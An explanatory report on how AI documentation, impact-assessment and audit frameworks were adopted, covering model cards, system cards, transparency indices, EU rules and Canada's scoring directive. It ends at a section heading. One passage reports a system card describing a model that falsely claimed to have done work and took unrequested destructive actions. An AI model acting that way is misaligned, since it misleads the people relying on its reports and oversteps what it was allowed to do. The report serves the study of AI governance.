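# Which AI audit and evaluation frameworks were adopted, and why

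## What an assessment framework is, and what counts as adopting one

An AI assessment framework is a published, reusable procedure or template for documenting, assessing, testing or auditing AI systems or the organisations that develop them. Some are short forms, such as the model card, proposed in 2019, which describes a trained model's intended uses, measured performance and limits. Others set out how a whole company should manage the risks of its AI. Researchers, companies, standards bodies and governments have published many frameworks since about 2018, when employers, lenders and courts were already using software to sort people.

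A handful of AI assessment frameworks became routine or entered the law. Many more drew signatures or citations and then faded, and how well known a framework was did not determine whether it lasted. In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) describe an adoption puzzle in which an organisation can know a framework, map its work to it and produce the expected documents, yet change nothing about what it notices, decides or corrects. Their example is one of the best-known frameworks, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

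Most frameworks that last have a sponsor, a body that promotes the framework and pays to maintain it. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), write safety policies for themselves. Hugging Face is a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets for download. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US agency for measurement and technical standards, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models. The UK AI Security Institute does similar testing for the British government. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act and enforces part of it. Canada's Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, sets the rules for how federal departments may automate decisions.

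### How many proposals, and how many with any testing

Reviews differ on how many schemes have been published. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022) began with 57 candidate ethics toolkits, found partly through Google searches of the kind a practitioner might try. In late 2022 Berman, Goyal and Madaio (*A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, 2024) listed 243 tools and kept 145 after removing bare formulas, general principles and tools that they could no longer find. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, 2024) had counted 390 audit tools by September 2023, but their list includes 75 statements of principle and similar documents, along with software for scraping websites. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (*The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, 2025) started from 1,313 papers and ended with 226 tools that offer concrete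 instructions. The lists overlap, so their totals can't be added together. Still, a company looking for help in 2023 had well over a hundred tools and procedures to choose from.

Few tools came with evidence that they worked. Kuehnert and colleagues found some form of validation for 82 of their 226 tools, or 36%, counting even a hypothetical case study or a test of the tool's code. Berman and colleagues read 37 publications on a sample of 27 tools and found mostly small studies of whether people could use the tool. Most of these studies did not assess whether using the tool changed how anyone built AI, which even an easy-to-use checklist may fail to do.

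Auditors' own accounts support this, at least for the early years. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) surveyed 152 auditors. Ojewale and colleagues report that 62% of them used existing tools such as AI Fairness 360, IBM's free software for measuring bias, but only 7% followed a standardised framework for the whole audit. Most therefore used existing tools without adopting a standardised framework. Ojewale's team also interviewed 35 practitioners, who often adapted tools or built their own.

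*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 empirical studies, found that many participants in studies before about 2023 had never heard of the tools that researchers showed them. Since then, many participants have already been using guidelines, documentation templates and fairness software, and adapting them to their own work. It remains unclear how common this is, because 106 of the studies relied on interviews, with 27 participants on average. Such studies can show that a practice exists but not what share of companies follow it. More than 120 of the studies also reported that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than the rest of AI development.

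### Five kinds of framework

The counts vary so much partly because the vocabulary is loose. In *Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen (2025) observes that people often use "auditing", "impact assessment", "red-teaming" and "evaluation" interchangeably. Four questions help separate the main kinds of assessment.

| Kind | Who does the work? | On what object? | Against what criteria? | Who sees the result? |
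|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | The makers of the model or dataset | A model, dataset or product | The headings of a template, usually with no pass mark | Anyone, if the makers publish it |
| Impact assessment | The organisation that builds or plans to use the system | The system and the people it may affect | A set of questions about possible harms | Managers, and sometimes a regulator or the public |
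| Evaluation | The developer's staff or outside testers | The behaviour of a model or system | A metric, a benchmark or a threshold | Whoever ordered the test, and others if that party agrees |
| Audit | People outside the team that built the system | A system, or a developer's practices | A law, a standard or the developer's own claims | The client, and others where a law or contract provides for it |
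| Management standard | The organisation's managers, sometimes with an outside certifier | The organisation's procedures | The clauses of the standard | Customers may see a certificate, while the evidence stays inside |

One measurement can serve several of these. Suppose a bank checks whether its loan model refuses women more often than men. If the bank's data scientists run the test before launch, that is an evaluation, and if they copy the figure into a public description of the model, that is documentation. An impact assessment would also cover who might lose access to credit and what they could do about it. If an outside firm repeats the measurement, compares the result with a legal threshold and signs a report, that is an audit. A management standard would require the bank to have a rule for such testing, for instance that someone runs the test every year and a named manager reads the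 result.

The line between evaluation and audit is the hardest to draw. *Audit Cards* (2025) treats the evaluation as the underlying assessment of the model and the audit as the formal, systematic process an organisation carries out around it. This definition allows a company to audit itself. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as systematic, independent and evidence-based, but also recognises internal audits by a company's own audit team. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard, in which third parties verify a frontier developer's claims and examine its practices, with deep access to non-public information. These audits cover the whole company, because a model can do harm even if the company never releases it.

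A company that reviews its own model may therefore count as audited under one definition and not under another. Costanza-Chock and colleagues warned that audits remain so poorly defined that outsiders struggle to check a company's claim to have had one. The narrower term "third-party audit", which avoids some of this problem, means an examination against stated criteria by a body that neither built the system nor belongs to its developer. The criteria matter as much as the independence. *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), a guide from the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, states that "without standards we have advice, not assurance".

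Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm, falls mostly under evaluation, but it does not always come with criteria. Bogen distinguishes red-teaming that looks for unforeseen harms, which needs variety and freedom, from red-teaming that probes a known safeguard, which needs specialist knowledge and perhaps a fixed protocol. Only the second kind gives the system something definite to pass or fail.

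Verma and colleagues note that companies rarely share internal audit findings with outsiders. Brundage and colleagues propose a compromise for frontier developers, in which the board, the executives and in some cases regulators get the full report and the public gets a summary or a redacted version. Management standards are even less directly about the product, and a company could follow one well and still release a bad model. *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026) describes NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, as scaffolding for an organisation's oversight, risk management and accountability.

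### Four levels of adoption

"Adoption" is as slippery a word as "audit". It can refer to any of four things:

- Endorsement: a body says that it will use the framework.
- Issue: documents or tests appear.
- Compliance: those documents or tests contain what the framework requires.
- Effect: a decision changes as a result.

If 100 companies promise to use a safety questionnaire, 60 might fill in at least part of it, 20 might answer every question properly, and 3 might delay or redesign a product because of what they find. A newspaper could accurately report that 100 companies back the questionnaire, that most of them use it, that only one in five complies, or that it changed products at just 3% of signatories.

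A sponsor can also change the reported rate by choosing a different denominator. Those 3 companies are 3% of the signatories, 5% of the users and 15% of the companies that answered in full. If 2,000 companies could have used the questionnaire, the rate is only 5% for endorsement and 0.15% for effect. If another 100 companies sign next year and do nothing further, the sponsor can truthfully announce that support has doubled.

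In real cases, a company can reach one level without reaching the levels before it. It can use a template that it never endorsed, and a half-finished assessment can stop a bad product. Effect is also the hardest level to observe. If a company finds no problem when it fills in the questionnaire, it may be right to change nothing. Some companies may quietly drop a risky plan to avoid writing it down, and others may credit the questionnaire with a delay that they had already decided on, so the figure of 3 could be too high or too low.

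Symbolic adoption means using a framework in a way that produces visible documents but doesn't change what the organisation decides. In the invented case, as many as 57 of the 60 users could be symbolic adopters. Deng and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found something similar in the use of fairness software. Many practitioners ran every fairness metric a toolkit offered without understanding them, then used the ones they picked to justify the model.

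Simons and Broniatowski divide effect further into governance activity (reviews, dashboards, committees), governance value (activity that helps an organisation see a problem, assign responsibility or correct it) and an actual reduction in risk. To test NIST's framework, they had a language model, GPT-5.5, play four roles at a lender, from system owner to senior executive. A language model then scored the 120 responses. The simulated staff had little difficulty turning the framework into tasks for their own roles. Whether those tasks amounted to governance depended heavily on the role, partly because some roles had better access to people with the authority to act. Risk reduction was rarer than governance value. No real company took part, and the study was not meant to predict what one would do, so the three categories are more useful than the scores.

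The Global Index on Responsible AI (2026) gives a rough measure of how often governments carry out the AI governance frameworks they have in force. It found evidence of implementation in only 55% of cases, and in 45% of cases in the Global South. These figures don't measure whether the frameworks had any effect.

### Problems of evidence

Failed frameworks are hard to study because reviewers find tools through papers, websites and earlier lists, and a template that nobody took up may no longer appear in any of these. Berman and colleagues dropped five tools because they were obsolete or no longer online. Others must never have reached a list, so any sample of published frameworks probably overstates the success rate.

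Private use, by contrast, can make adoption look lower than it is, because a company may run a test before every launch and never mention it. Direct measures of adoption, such as a tool's monthly users, are not public, so Berman and colleagues used substitutes. Among their 27 tools, 13 had more than 20 academic citations, 8 had more than 40 copies of their code on the software site GitHub, and 8 showed signs of adoption in industry. They found no evidence of use for 7 tools, even though they had tried to pick widely adopted ones. Those 7 may still have been used without leaving public evidence.

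Citations don't prove that anyone used a framework, because papers that attack it or merely list it among related work also add to its citation count. Copies of its code are slightly better evidence, but a programmer can copy a repository and never run it. For most frameworks, the public record is much better evidence that an organization issued or endorsed the framework than that anyone complied with it. Showing that a framework had an effect usually requires inside access or a documented decision.

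Even when companies have clearly adopted a framework, the reason may be unclear, because law and practice shape each other. Lawmakers copy what companies already do, and companies adopt what they expect the law to require. Deng and colleagues report that European practitioners often traced their familiarity with responsible AI to the EU's data protection law, which suggests that law drove practice. They also cite a study in which toolkit builders worked with policy experts, some of whom had helped draft the AI Act, so that the toolkits would match the coming rules. Such a toolkit might spread because of the law before the law takes effect. Since dates alone cannot show the cause, it helps more to know what companies were doing before anyone proposed the law, or how companies covered by it differ from similar ones that are not.

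## Model cards, datasheets and system cards

Documentation mostly means filling in a template, so it requires less of a developer than any other kind of assessment framework. Three templates appeared in 2018: the datasheet for datasets in March, IBM's FactSheet for AI services in August, and the model card for trained models in October. Timnit Gebru co-wrote both the datasheet and model card papers, and the later versions of all three papers cite one another. The templates appeared at about the same time, had the same audience and shared some authors, so any large difference in uptake probably has other causes.

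### What the three templates asked for

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that anyone who releases a trained model should publish a record of one or two pages with it. The paper, which they presented at a conference in January 2019, suggests nine sections:

- Model details: who built the model, when, which version it is and what type of model.
- Intended use: the tasks and users the developer had in mind, and uses that are out of scope.
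- Factors: the groups of people, the equipment (such as cameras) and the conditions (such as lighting) that might change how well the model works.
- Metrics: the measures of performance, the decision thresholds and the reasons for choosing them.
- Evaluation data: the datasets behind the reported results.
- Training data: the same information about the data the model learned from, where the developer can give it.
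- Quantitative analyses: the results, broken down by the chosen factors.
- Ethical considerations: sensitive data, possible harms and what the developer did about them.
- Caveats and recommendations: anything else a user should know, such as groups missing from the tests.

Mitchell and colleagues mainly wanted model cards to report separate results for each relevant group and for combinations of groups, because an overall accuracy figure can hide the fact that a model works badly for a few people. To show why combinations matter, they cite a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid accused General Motors of not hiring Black women. The judges concluded that the company could not be discriminating because it hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories, but all the secretaries were white and all the Black factory workers were men.

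The paper includes two finished cards. One describes a model that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities, and gives four error rates for men and women, for young and old, and for each combination. When the model labelled a face as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for any other group. The other card covers two versions of a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity. The first version did badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", as some of its users had already found, and the later version did much better. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that routinely producing a card might have exposed the problem sooner.

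Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledged two weaknesses. First, they wrote that details of the training data "may not be possible to provide in practice", for instance because the data are proprietary. In that case, the template asks only for basic facts about who is in the data. Second, a card's accuracy depends on the honesty of the people who write it. The researchers doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones, and recommended using them alongside other checks, including third-party audits.

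Datasheets came from electronics, where even the simplest component comes with a sheet listing its test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed a seven-part questionnaire on a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. It asks, for example, whether the people in the data consented, how much the workers who collected it were paid and which tasks the dataset is unsuitable for. The paper advises dataset makers to read the questions before collecting any data, because an awkward question may lead them to change their plans. For the same reason, Gebru and colleagues opposed automating the process and worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers.

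In early trials, product teams at two large American technology companies tended to skip the datasheet's questions on law and ethics when these were grouped in one section, so Gebru and colleagues spread them across the other sections. On a lawyer's advice, they also replaced explicit questions about regulatory compliance with questions about relevant facts. They acknowledged that a datasheet takes time and can expose the company to legal risk, and predicted that dataset makers would probably write datasheets only if the task fitted their existing way of working.

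*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), a paper by IBM researchers, argued that suppliers should document a whole AI service rather than a single model or dataset, because safe components can make up an unsafe system. A speech translation service, for example, may combine several models trained on many datasets, and the customer deals with none of them directly. A FactSheet would cover the service's purpose, performance, safety, security and lineage (the record of which data and model versions went into it). It was modelled on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states that its own tests show a product meets a standard. But no such standard existed for AI, and the paper warned that suppliers who choose their own metrics may choose flattering ones.

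Arnold and colleagues at IBM expected FactSheets to start as a voluntary practice and spread through peer pressure and customer demand, as energy labels on appliances had. They thought third-party certification might follow for the highest-stakes uses. They wanted software to fill in nearly all of a FactSheet as engineers built the service, whereas Gebru's team wanted people to complete datasheets by hand.

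### How far each template spread

Early adoption of datasheets was promising. Gebru and colleagues reported that by early 2020 academics had released several datasets with datasheets, Microsoft, Google and IBM were piloting them internally, and Google had published a lighter version, the data card, with a large set of images. Later evidence of adoption is thinner. *A Checklist to Publish Collections as Data in GLAM Institutions* (2023), on galleries, libraries, archives and museums, notes that the British Library includes datasheets with its datasets, but still calls this innovative five years after datasheets were proposed. A textbook, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), advises organisations to require a datasheet for every training dataset they admit to their registries, but this endorsement doesn't show how many organisations do so.

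It is even less clear how many suppliers ever published a FactSheet. The two samples in the original paper describe fictitious services. Documenting a whole service became common at frontier developers some years later, though under another name and without IBM's format.

The model card, by contrast, gained the support of an influential company, Hugging Face. Its site stores each model in a repository, a folder of files that anyone can download, and displays the README.md file as the repository's front page. Hugging Face treats that file as the model card. It publishes a guide to writing cards and a tool for creating them by filling in a form, and its software for training models can write part of the card automatically. Developers who want strangers to download a model have to describe it anyway, and on Hugging Face they do so in the model card. Datasets on the site have cards too, so a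 shorter document similar to the datasheet has spread in the same way.

This is close to what Gebru and colleagues predicted about existing workflows. It also lowered the standard for documentation, because a two-sentence README file counts as a card.

### What 32,111 cards contained

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) covers every model on Hugging Face as of 1 October 2022. Of the 74,970 repositories, 32,111 (42.8%) had a model card, although the paper's text also gives 44.2%. Models with cards accounted for 90.5% of all downloads, but only 6,392 of the 20,455 accounts that had uploaded models (31%) had written a card. The shares of repositories, downloads and accounts are all fair measures of issue, the second level of adoption.

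To see what the cards contained, Liang and colleagues used software that searched for keywords associated with each section.

| Section | Share of all 32,111 cards | Share of the 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most cards described how the developer trained the model, but few covered how well it worked or where it failed. Even among the cards for the 100 most popular models, fewer than half had an evaluation section and about two in five discussed limitations. These cards averaged 521 words, compared with 191 for all cards.

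Only 26.9% of evaluation sections discussed actual scores, so only about 4% of all cards did. The true figure may be somewhat higher, since Liang and colleagues identified topics with software that can miss unusual wording. The scores they found were typically averages over a whole test set, so the breakdown by group that Mitchell and colleagues had put at the centre of the card was rare. That breakdown also isn't among the sections that the study took from Hugging Face's own guidance. By the time the template spread, it had gained a section on environmental impact and lost the one on factors.

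The share of cards with an environmental section was rising, one of the few improvements, mainly because of automation. Model-building software had generated 542 of the 639 sections, and their text matched its template exactly. A developer could publish an estimate of carbon emissions without thinking about it. Gebru and colleagues wanted to avoid such unthinking documentation, although the estimate may still be useful to a reader.

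Model card sections other than training and environmental impact were becoming less common over time. Liang and colleagues interpret this partly as a growing reluctance to discuss limitations. A change in who was uploading models could also explain it. The number of models was doubling every 22 weeks, and if many newcomers were hobbyists or students who wrote less, the average card would have become shorter even if established developers wrote as much as before.

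### Did a card raise downloads?

Developers would have a selfish reason to write good cards if doing so attracted users. In November 2022, Liang and colleagues tested whether detailed cards increase downloads. They picked 42 fairly popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words, and one of the paper's authors, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each. The cards averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. The team compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after adding the cards, and used 92 similar models without new cards as a control group.

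Researchers uploaded the model cards in two batches, a week apart, and only the second, smaller batch showed a benefit. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, about the same as the control group's 2.4%. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the control group showed no significant change.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have masked an effect in the first batch. This doesn't seem convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and a holiday should reduce downloads in the control group too. With so few models, a few becoming popular for unrelated reasons could produce a rise like the one in the second batch. The experiment doesn't show whether cards attract users. Models with cards do get most of the downloads, but this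 may be because developers of popular models have more reason to write a card.

Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to steer people away from models that didn't suit their purpose. A card that did this well might reduce downloads, so even a clear rise in downloads would have been weak evidence that cards were working as intended.

### From model cards to system cards

A two-page model card suits a smile detector, which has one task and a few obvious ways to fail. A chatbot that writes code, gives medical advice and operates other software has no single intended use, and its behaviour depends on filters and instructions outside the model. Frontier developers therefore began publishing system cards, which are longer reports on the safety tests and safeguards for a major release. OpenAI issued one with GPT-4 in March 2023. The system card is named after the model card but resembles IBM's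 FactSheet more, because it covers the whole product. Developers use the terms "system card" and "model card" loosely, however, and some still publish 40-page "model cards".

Companies soon committed publicly to the practice. In July 2023, at the White House, several leading companies promised to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the current state of the art. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, a larger group that included Elon Musk's xAI promised to disclose its models' capabilities, inappropriate uses and risk assessment results. Both promises were voluntary, and a developer can avoid the first by deciding that a release doesn't advance the state of the art.

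Companies have since been inconsistent about publishing this documentation. Google released Gemini 2.5 in 2025 well before publishing its model card and technical report. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the delay led British lawmakers to question whether the company had kept its public commitments. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, its main model that year. Nolan's *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025) notes that OpenAI has also released models before their model cards.

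The Grok 4 case drew the most attention. xAI released the model in July 2025 without a card, and did not answer Nolan's questions about whether one existed. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, a competitor, called the lack of reporting "reckless". He pointed out that outsiders couldn't tell which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly or whether the results called for more safeguards. xAI then published a card dated 20 August, about six weeks after the launch.

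Criticism may have hastened that card, though xAI may also have already planned it. But in 2026 the trade publication Forkast reported that xAI had launched Grok 4.5 with no model card, system card or safety benchmarks. The same article contrasts this with OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model claiming to have done work it hadn't and taking destructive actions nobody had asked for. A developer that publishes such findings about its own product is doing more than producing a document for show, even if readers can't tell from the card whether the findings delayed or changed the release.

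xAI did issue a card for its next model on time, or nearly so. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated 12 August and states that its primary purpose is to detail the model's capabilities "in quantitative and objective terms". About 20 of its 40 pages report tests of coding, office work, engineering, research and search, mostly in charts ranking Grok against competitors. About 11 pages cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical knowledge, resistance to misuse, mental health and honesty. Five days after publication, xAI corrected four results, including those on self-harm and honesty, and recorded the corrections in a changelog.

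The charts are appropriate, because one original purpose of the model card was to help people choose a suitable model. But the contents page has no heading for results by age, sex, race or any other group. The card describes the pretraining data in half a sentence, as public data, internally generated data and other data the company has rights to. A reader can learn a good deal about what Grok 4.6 can do but almost nothing about who it might serve badly, although the 2019 template called for both.

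### Scoring what companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures documentation at large developers more broadly. Researchers at Stanford and other universities choose 100 indicators, each a piece of information that a company could disclose about its main model. They gather what the company has published and score it out of 100, and the company can reply before the score becomes final. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) divides the current indicators into 34 on the resources used to build the model (such as data, labour and computing power), 30 on the model itself (its properties, risks and release) and 36 on its use (by whom, under what rules and with what effects).

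The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40.69 in December 2025. The three editions differ in several ways, so we can't conclude from these averages alone that companies became more open and then less open.

In 2023 the researchers scored ten companies on information that was already public. In 2024 they kept the same indicators but asked companies to submit reports, which could include information not previously public. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which accounted for much of the rise in scores. The 2024 score therefore partly measures what companies will disclose when a university asks them. The request still increased disclosure, and some companies set up internal processes to prepare their reports.

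Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators for 2025. They added new topics, merged old ones and required more detail for some points, so a company could lose points without withdrawing any disclosures. Four of the 13 companies were also new: Alibaba (which scored 26), DeepSeek (32), Midjourney (14) and xAI (14). Without them the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall from 58.

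Some companies did become less open, however. Wan and colleagues found that some had stopped disclosing information they disclosed in 2024. Even AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, stopped reporting the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and Mistral's from 55 to 18. Stricter marking alone seems unlikely to explain such large drops. Companies also became less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. The researchers compiled the information themselves for the six scored companies that didn't submit a report, including Anthropic and xAI.

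Scores in 2025 ranged from 14, for xAI and Midjourney, to 95 for IBM, the highest in any edition. IBM was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it, and it let outside parties such as auditors see the data. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to other businesses were much more open than those selling to consumers. Business customers may ask more questions, roughly as IBM's researchers predicted in 2018. The index can't show that FactSheets contributed to IBM's score, however.

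The large frontier developers scored in the middle. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a high one. They publish many tests of capabilities and risks, usually with too little detail for anyone to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, which matters because a model may have memorised the answers.

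Some of the missing information is basic. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, scored zero on the group of indicators that includes a model's size, components and architecture. Companies that now publish long safety reports therefore omit some of the information in the first section of the two-page 2019 model card, which covers the type of model and its basic architecture.

Stanford does not appear to have published a 2026 edition as of 5 December, though the 2025 edition came out on 9 December 2025. The 2025 scores cover models such as o3, Claude 4 and Grok 3, which their developers have since replaced. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is more recent, but it grades companies on safety practice as a whole, so its results can't extend the series.

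### Documentation as a legal duty

By the time these scores appeared, some disclosure had become mandatory. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to keep technical documentation on them, though many open-source models are exempt. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies can use to show they comply. Its transparency chapter contains a template, the Model Documentation Form.

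The form covers many of the topics the index found companies most secretive about. Developers must state the model's architecture, size, release date, licence and distribution channels. They must describe its intended and prohibited uses, the main steps of training, and how they obtained and selected the data. They must also state how much computing power and energy the training took. The form includes a question about measures to detect bias in the data but doesn't require test results by group.

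The form differs from a model card mainly in who reads it. Each item is marked to show who is entitled to it: the Commission's AI Office, national authorities or the companies that build products on the model. The AI Office and national authorities receive their items only on request. Product builders get a smaller set, enough to understand what the model can and can't do. The code only encourages developers to consider publishing some of the information. A company could therefore complete the whole form and still score poorly on the transparency index, which counts only public information.

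This makes it hard for outsiders to judge how widely companies use the form. A company that signs the code has endorsed the form, but it normally keeps the completed document in its files. Regulators may end up much better informed than the index suggests, or they may seldom ask for the document.

Training data is a partial exception. The AI Act separately requires a public summary of the content used to train a general-purpose model, and California's AB 2013 has required high-level summaries for generative AI systems since 1 January 2026. Both require only a small part of what a datasheet covers, and a summary written after training comes too late to affect how the data is collected.

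Even so, xAI sued to block the California law, arguing that it forces the company to give up trade secrets and compels speech in violation of the US Constitution, as *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains. Anthropic and OpenAI published their summaries, according to the legal research group LawAI.

xAI reportedly launched Grok 4.5 without a card, but the blogger Maynard describes a summary for the model under the EU's AI Act. He found no equivalent for Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but cautions that one is required only if Moonshot offers the model in the EU. The European Commission calls its template for these summaries a "common minimal baseline". Maynard found no public reaction from the Commission to the Grok filing, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether it meets that baseline.

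## Algorithmic impact assessments

An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured review of how an automated system may affect people. Ideally it happens before deployment, early enough for the organisation to change the system or drop it, whereas a model card describes a system that already exists. The idea comes from environmental and privacy impact assessments, which differ greatly from each other in the role they give outsiders.

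Environmental assessment began with the US National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970. Under the rules that followed, a federal agency planning a project as disruptive as a dam had to publish a draft statement of the likely effects and the alternatives, invite comments and respond to them. The agency could still choose the most damaging option, but opponents could sue over an inadequate statement and delay the project until the agency improved the statement.

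Governments began adopting privacy impact assessments in the 1990s, but the organisations that write them mostly keep them internal. EU data protection law, for example, requires organisations to assess risky uses of personal data but not to publish the result.

In 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research group then based at New York University, proposed an assessment for public agencies that was closer to the environmental kind. Its report *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, by Reisman, Schultz, Crawford and Whittaker, called for five things:

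- Self-assessment: the agency reviews its existing and planned systems for bias and other harms.
- Outside access: independent researchers can examine the systems, including after launch.
- Public notice: the agency discloses its systems and assessments, and does so before it acquires a new system.
- Public comment: people can raise concerns and get answers.
- A right to challenge: people can contest a poor assessment, or a harmful use that the agency has failed to correct.

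An agency can do the first of these alone. The other four give people outside the agency some hold over it.

### How Canada scores a system

A year later, Canada's Treasury Board made an assessment of the same name compulsory for federal departments in its Directive on Automated Decision-Making. *Canada Trends and Developments* (Arnold, Piovesan and colleagues, 2026) calls the directive one of the first binding rules on a government's use of automated decisions. The directive is an administrative policy, not an act of Parliament.

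The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets five conditions, and a system falls under the directive only if it meets all of them:

- A federal department uses it. About 97 institutions count as departments, but the tax agency's founding law exempts it.
- The department developed or bought it after 1 April 2020, or has changed it significantly since then.
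- It makes or supports an administrative decision, which is one that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests.
- It replaces or assists human judgement.
- It is in production, which includes a pilot with real applicants.

Coverage doesn't depend on the type of technology. Software that follows hand-written rules can be covered, as can a tool that only summarises an applicant's file for an officer. Chatbots that direct visitors to government websites and spam filters are not covered.

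The senior official in charge of the programme, usually an assistant deputy minister, is responsible for the assessment. Staff complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and the department publishes the second version on the government's open data site. The questionnaire now has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which it last updated in May 2026. An earlier version had 51 and 34.

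Under the wording that the Secretariat circulated in its *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), for example, staff must state why they want to automate the decision and whether they considered doing without automation. They are also asked whether the algorithm will be a trade secret, whether its workings will be hard to explain and whether the training data contain biases. For each kind of harm, such as harm to people's health or finances, they rate the impact on a four-level scale from "little to no impact" to "very high impact" and explain the rating.

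The risk questions are worth up to 169 points, and the total from the answers is the raw impact score. The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points. If the department gets at least 80% of these, or 62 points, it deducts 15% from the raw impact score; otherwise it deducts nothing. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four impact levels applies to the system.

Suppose a department wants a system that decides on its own whether to approve or refuse applications for a small benefit. The points in the last column are invented.

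| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Points in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 11 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 29 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 90 |

The raw score is 90 out of 169, or 53%, which is Level III. If the department earns 61 mitigation points, the system stays at Level III, but with 62 the score falls to 90 × 0.85 = 76.5, or 45%, which is Level II.

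The level determines what the department has to do. These are the main differences in the 2023 text of the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the Treasury Board amended in June 2025:

| Requirement | Level I (0–25%) | Level II (26–50%) | Level III (51–75%) | Level IV (76–100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
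| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Notice and a published description of the system |
| Explanation | General account of common results | Individual explanation of a refusal | Individual explanation of a refusal | Individual explanation of a refusal |
| Human involvement | None required | None required | A human makes the final decision | A human makes the final decision |
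| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

At every level, the department must test for bias before launch, consult its lawyers and tell people how they can challenge a decision.

In the example, a single mitigation point determines whether the system may refuse applicants on its own. At Level III, the department would have to redesign it so that an official made each decision. One point can make the same difference for any raw score from 87 to 99. A system with enough mitigation points reaches Level IV only if its raw score is above 150 out of 169, so the strictest rules apply to very few well-documented systems.

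Another weakness in the instructions is that staff who don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But for risk questions, it means a department that knows little about its system may get a lower risk score than one that has investigated it.

An expert reviewer might catch such errors. The Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) tells reviewers to check the answers against the evidence first. If they find a discrepancy that calls for a new assessment, they are to stop until the department has dealt with it. Reviewers should have at least five years' relevant experience and must disclose conflicts of interest, including payment for the review. But the department picks the reviewer, and it can publish a summary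 instead of the full review. Level I systems need no review, so a department that understates the risks enough to get a Level I rating avoids review altogether.

### How many assessments Canada has published

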